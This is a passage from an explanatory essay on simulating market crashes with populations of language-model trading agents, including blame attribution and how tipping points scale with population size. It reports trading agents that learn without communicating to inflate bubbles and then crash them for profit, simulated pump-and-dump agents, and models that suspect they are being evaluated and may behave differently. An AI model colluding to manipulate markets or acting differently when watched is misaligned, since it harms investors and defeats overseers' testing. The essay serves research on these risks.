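The researchers also give reasons to think the simulated extremes really are too small. Their traders act independently and keep the same habits throughout a run, so they rarely all withdraw at once. The price moves in proportion to the difference between buying and selling, so price changes add up many independent orders and tend to follow a bell curve. The researchers also discarded any of Mistral's answers that failed plausibility checks, which removed the most extreme behaviour. A simulator can thus produce roughly the right number of small crashes but hardly any huge ones, and splitting can't correct that error.

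### Tracing a crash to particular trades

Simulated crashes might show which behaviour to restrict even if the simulator gets their probabilities wrong. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide the blame for an extreme event among the agents' actions.

Suppose the price falls by 2% if only agent A sells, by 4% if only B sells, and by 10% if both do. A's sale adds 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes after B's, an average of 4. B's sale adds 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes after A's, an average of 6. These averages are the agents' shares of the fall, and they add up to the full 10%.

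The exact calculation has to cover every possible combination of actions. One of Tang and colleagues' simulated markets had 10 language-model agents and lasted about 27 steps on average. That makes about 270 actions and 10⁸¹ combinations, so they estimated the shares from 1,000 random samples. To leave an action out, they replaced it with a safe one and recalculated the market. In a smaller version with 20 actions, they could also compute the shares exactly, and the estimates were nearly identical.

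They then removed the ten actions assigned the most blame, which lowered the market's volatility at the time of the event by 51% to 78%, depending on the language model. Removing ten random actions changed it by less than 9%. Most of the risk in these markets built up just before the event, but in a simulated economy where agents chose how much to work and spend, most of it had usually built up before the halfway point.

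But when Tang and colleagues remove an action, they leave all the others unchanged. In a cascade, an early sale does much of its harm by prompting other agents to sell, and this method attributes that harm to the agents that followed. Rerunning the agents' decisions would correct this but require a huge number of new queries. The removals show that the method identifies influential actions inside the simulator, but nobody can rerun 6 May 2010 without the fund's sale to see whether it would also work on a real crash.

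### Speculators that learn to create bubbles

Agents can also cause a crash because they profit from it. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes simulated speculators that learn to trade by trial and error and can plan ahead. Some other investors in the market buy after prices rise. Without communicating, the speculators learn to buy together, which draws these investors in and inflates a bubble, and then to sell together at a profit, which causes a crash.

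This kind of coordination is hard to sustain. Once the bubble is large, each speculator gains by selling before the others, and if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator that stops cooperating. The simulated speculators overcame both problems, and destabilised the market when enough investors were following price trends.

Goldstein (2026), who developed the model with Dou and a third economist, argues that realism is less of a concern in such experiments than in experiments on people. A laboratory study may use students in place of professional traders, whereas an experimenter can test the same program that a firm will use. This is a good argument about the agents but not about the rest of the market, because the bubbles depend on how strongly other investors follow trends, which the modellers have to assume. It also holds only if the program behaves in the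 experiment as it would in use, and language models may not.

### Agents that recognise the test

A language model may have memorized how a famous event ended, so replaying that event can be a poor test of a simulated market. Wang and Saxena showed their models a false 2013 report, posted from a hacked Associated Press account, that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Gemini sold in 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers changed "Barack Obama" to "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases.

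That difference is large enough to reverse a forecast. In a market of 300 Gemini agents, a 96% selling rate means 288 sales within one four-minute cycle, and the simulated market crashed in every run. With the original wording, only about 84 agents would sell in the first cycle. When 100 agents sold in response to the false headline about the accounts, the market crashed in only 2% of runs, so a replay with the real name would probably have looked safe.

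Testers can reduce this problem by changing names and dates, or by replaying only events that happened after the model's training data ends. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested trading agents and found that only 50 reported the basic precaution of separating their data by date so that later information could not leak into the test.

A model may also suspect that it is being tested even if it has never seen the test before. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Those were tests of the model's conduct, not simulated markets, and a model that suspects a test may still act normally. If it does change its behaviour, it might trade too cautiously, which would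 make the simulated market too calm, or it might think the money is imaginary and trade more recklessly than it would for a real customer.

Splitting could make this error worse, because it concentrates on the runs closest to disaster, and a crashing market is more likely to look staged to the agents than a calm one. Simulated trades could then closely match real trades on ordinary days, even though the agents behave differently than they would in a real crash in the runs that determine the estimate.

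### Which outputs have been checked

| Output | What researchers have compared it with |
|---|---|
| Shape of the 2010 fall and recovery | The real crash; several models match it |
| Warning signals about a minute ahead | Real orders from two exchanges, which confirmed the findings |
| Everyday habits of language-model traders | Experiments with human traders; a good match |
| Size of extreme price movements | Real Bitcoin crashes; far too small, though the benchmark is too high |
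| Frequency of crashes | A broad target range |
| Number of language-model agents that causes a crash | Other settings of the same simulated market |
| Effect of halts and limits on those agents | Other settings of the same simulated market |

An estimate of the chance of a crash depends mostly on the last four rows, where the evidence is weakest. Studying very small crashes could help improve the estimate. In 2021, 99 heavily traded American shares had about ten ultrafast price jumps each, leaving aside one share that had 444. If a simulator produced 100 per share each year, or none, it would be wrong about how often trading runs short of buyers or sellers, and an analyst could discover this without waiting for another crash like the one in 2010. Matching the rate would still not show that the simulator gets large cascades right.

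## Do small test populations predict large ones?

Even a simulator that reproduced real crashes would usually contain far fewer agents than the real population. Wang and Saxena tested up to 800 trading agents, while Robinhood already had more than 150,000 accounts for such agents.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a test population of 1,000 collapses once 30 of its agents are faulty. In a population of a million, the tipping point might still be 30 faulty agents, or it might be 3%, which is 30,000. The evaluator can't tell which from a test at one size, so they have to test several sizes and see how the tipping point moves. Physicists call this kind of analysis finite-size scaling. They measure how an abrupt change shifts and sharpens as a system grows, then use the pattern to predict what a much larger system would do.

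### Why a tipping point looks blurred in a small population

A tipping point is sharp only in a very large population. If agents differ in how easily others influence them, one group of 100 may happen to contain many easily influenced agents and tip early, while another tips late. In groups of a million, these differences average out, so the groups tip at nearly the same point.

*Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2026) calculates the size of this effect for a simple kind of cascade. Each agent joins once the active share of the whole population reaches that agent's own randomly drawn threshold, and never drops out. In one version of the model, the final active share rises smoothly to 100% as the starting share approaches the tipping point. At the tipping point itself, an infinite population would become fully active, but some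 agents in a finite population of size N stay inactive, and their share shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3). In the simulated example, that share was about 1.52 × N^(−1/3), or 15% of a population of 1,000 and 1.5% of a million. The transition is blurred over a range of starting shares that shrinks at the same rate.

Catastrophes are more like another version of the model, in which the final active share jumps from a quarter to 100% when the starting share passes one ninth. This version has the same equation, and so the same tipping point, as the earlier example in which each agent watches four others. In large populations, the chance of a full cascade from a starting share ρ approaches

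½[1 + erf(1.743 × (ρ − 1/9) × √N)]

where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. By this formula, the chance climbs from 10% to 90% over a range of about 1.04/√N, which is 3.3 percentage points for 1,000 agents and 0.1 points for a million. If the starting share is two points below the tipping point, a population of 1,000 will occasionally tip, but a population of a million almost never will. An evaluator therefore can't apply a collapse rate from a small test to a large population, even if the share of faulty agents is the same.

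The error in this formula shrinks very slowly as the number of agents, N, grows. It is proportional to N^(−1/6), so going from 1,000 agents to a million reduces it only to about a third, and Ishikawa and Fontanari could still see it with 10 million. Small populations tip somewhat less easily than the formula implies, because chance gaps between the agents' thresholds stall some cascades.

Despite the blurring, the tipping point in this model settles at a fixed share of the population, so a test with a few thousand agents would roughly locate it. But the model has no network or market, and every agent responds to the population as a whole.

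### A simulated market with up to 2,000 agents

Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026), in *WolfSociety*, simulated societies in which agents exchange messages over a social network and trade in a shared market for 30 days. The ordinary agents have different habits, such as following price trends or avoiding risk. The harmful agents run a pump-and-dump scheme: they buy a thinly traded asset, promote it to others, and sell once the price has risen. Each day has a severity score:

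severity = min(q/0.55, max(d/0.21, L/0.85))

Here q measures how far harmful messages have spread, d measures how distorted the price has become, and L measures how hard it has become to trade. The society collapses if the score reaches 1 on any day, which requires both that harmful messages spread widely and that the market is in serious trouble. The researchers chose the three cutoffs for the simulation, not to match real markets.

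They ran each combination of society size and harmful share 12 times, and estimated the share at which half of the runs collapse.

| Agents in the society | Harmful share at which half of runs collapse | Number of harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 5 |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7 |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11 |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44 |

It took more harmful agents to collapse the larger societies, but a smaller share of the population. A power law fits the table fairly well, with the share proportional to N^(−0.222). When Zhang and colleagues predicted the result for each size from the other five, the power law was off by about 10% on average, compared with about 24% for a constant share.

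The estimated exponent depends heavily on the largest society, falling from 0.222 to 0.176 without it. In the two largest societies, the 50% point was the highest share tested, so nobody knows how often they collapse above it. The researchers resampled their runs 10,000 times to measure the uncertainty, and only 37% of the resamples had a 50% point at all six sizes.

The result also depends very little on language models. At most ten agents in each society used one, and the rest followed programmed rules. The tipping share fell in much the same way when every agent followed rules, and when any of five other models replaced DeepSeek V3.2.

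In another experiment, the number of harmful agents stayed fixed at a number between 1 and 12 while the society grew. Below the tipping point, a society ten times as large had a severity score about one eighth as high. The market's capacity to absorb trades doesn't explain this decline, which was similar whether that capacity stayed fixed, grew with the square root of the society's size or grew in proportion to it.

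The researchers tried using these fixed-number runs as an easy way to find the tipping point, since most of the runs stay well below it. They again predicted the tipping point for each population size from the other five sizes. The prediction was almost exactly right for 100 agents but only about half the true share for 1,000 and 2,000. Predictions based on mild failures got the direction of the size effect right but greatly overestimated its strength.

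The number of contacts each agent had affected the tipping share more than how strongly agents conformed. Doubling the average number of contacts lowered the tipping share by 1.7 percentage points, about half its usual value. Making agents conform more had no clear effect on the tipping share, although it made their decisions depend much more on the messages they received. When harmful messages could travel only one step from their source, the chance of collapse never reached 50% in the tested range. Hiding the scheme's effect on prices from the agents barely changed the tipping share, so the collapses depended mainly on how far messages spread and much less on a spiral of falling prices.

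### From 2,000 agents to a million

To extend the power law, an analyst can start from 4.7% at 100 agents. A million agents is 10,000 times as many, so the predicted tipping share is

4.7% × 10,000^(−0.222) ≈ 0.6%

or about 6,000 harmful agents. The table compares this with other assumptions. The exponents of 0.15 and 0.30 are illustrative, but both are close to the ends of the 95% interval of 0.152 to 0.283. The row in which the share levels off comes from fitting the curve 1.9% + 28%/√N to the same six sizes, which it matches almost as well as the power law does.

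| Assumption | Tipping share at a million agents | Harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| Same number as at 2,000 agents | 0.004% | 44 |
| Power law, exponent 0.30 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| Power law, exponent 0.222 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| Power law, exponent 0.15 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| Share levels off | 1.9% | 19,000 |
| Same share as at 2,000 agents | 2.2% | 22,000 |

The number of harmful agents needed rose at every step, which is evidence against the first row. The data are not enough to tell which of the other rows is closest, because the tests covered only a twentyfold range of population sizes, and a million agents is 500 times the size of the largest society tested.

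A test with 100,000 agents could help show which curve is more accurate. At that size, the fitted power law predicts a tipping share of about 1.0% and the levelling curve about 2.0%, a difference that a modest number of runs should reveal. The test would need few language-model calls, because almost all the agents follow rules. The calls for the main set of runs cost Zhang and colleagues only $1.62.

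Even a precise tipping share would not give the probability of a collapse, because that probability also depends on how likely many agents are to turn harmful at once.

### Small groups that overturn a convention

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli looked for tipping points in what language-model agents agree on. They had pairs of agents play a word-matching game. Once a population had settled on one word, they added a committed minority of agents that always chose another. The size of minority needed to overturn the established word depended on which two words were competing.

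*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended this to large populations of four small open models, using the mean-field method described earlier. In populations of agents running one DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% could replace "sadness" with "joy", but the reverse change took more than 63%. Some changes needed no committed agents, and others were impossible with any number of them.

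The required share also rose or fell as the population grew, depending on the model and the words, but it eventually settled at a constant that matched the mean-field prediction. This supports the idea that tipping shares level off, although these agents met at random and had no market or fixed network.

The test size needed varies widely. In their earlier study of word choices, Flint and colleagues found that two agents were enough to show which word a large population would choose in one case, but in another, chance still affected the outcome with around 10,000 agents. A small test could even predict the wrong word. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

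A population that resists a direct switch from one word to another may still switch in stages. In one case with a Qwen model, replacing "sadness" with "fear" directly required a committed group of 17%, but 14% was enough if the group promoted "surprise" first. Fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word required less total commitment than the direct change. But Flint and colleagues warn that the available routes can change with population size, so a small test might miss one that works in a large population.

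The length of a test can also affect whether a minority succeeds. For most models, the 2025 study gave the minority only 30 rounds to succeed, while the later study allowed up to 1,000. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulated simple agents with a committed minority that could move around the network. In many settings, the minority always won if the simulation ran long enough. A minority that fails in a short test may therefore still succeed if the agents keep interacting for months.

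Some effects of population size come from how well the agents process information. De Marzo and colleagues found that large groups of agents can fail to agree because each agent follows the majority less strongly as the group grows. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this to how well the underlying model perceives the majority, and argues that finite-size scaling is the wrong tool for studying it. The better method is to measure the agents' response at each group size and find where it becomes too weak for agreement. A newer model that perceives majorities better could remove the limit on group size.

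### Changes that no scaling law captures

Anthropic found that the effect of team size changed between generations of its own models. It asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours and measured the fraction of their proposed code changes that ended up in the shared project. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, this fraction fell steeply as teams grew. Teams of 80 agents proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but left most unfinished.

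Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview largely avoided the problem, but only because their agents rarely worked on the same files. Sonnet 5's agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. A curve fitted to the older models would have badly underestimated how many changes a large team of newer agents could complete, because the newer agents divided the work differently.

Agents can also take on new roles. When Anthropic had 45 agents search for security flaws together, some built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Agents can create simple institutions too. In another experiment, three agents had conflicting instructions about which programming language to use for the same software. In several runs with Mythos 5, they agreed to hold a performance contest, and the losers gave up their original tasks. Such arrangements could make a large population safer than a small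 one, or create a new point of failure if all the agents come to depend on the same contest or tool.

The simulated market with up to 2,000 agents kept the same mix of roles, rules for forming links and strategies for the harmful agents at every size, which made the sizes comparable. Real populations are likely to reorganise as they grow. Suppose that 2,000 trading agents get their news from 100 services with 20 subscribers each. A false report from one service misleads 1% of the agents, which is below the tipping share of 2.2%. If the population grows to a million and two services come to supply everyone equally, one false report misleads half of the agents. Assuming that misled agents do as much damage as harmful ones, that share is far above every tipping share in the extrapolation.
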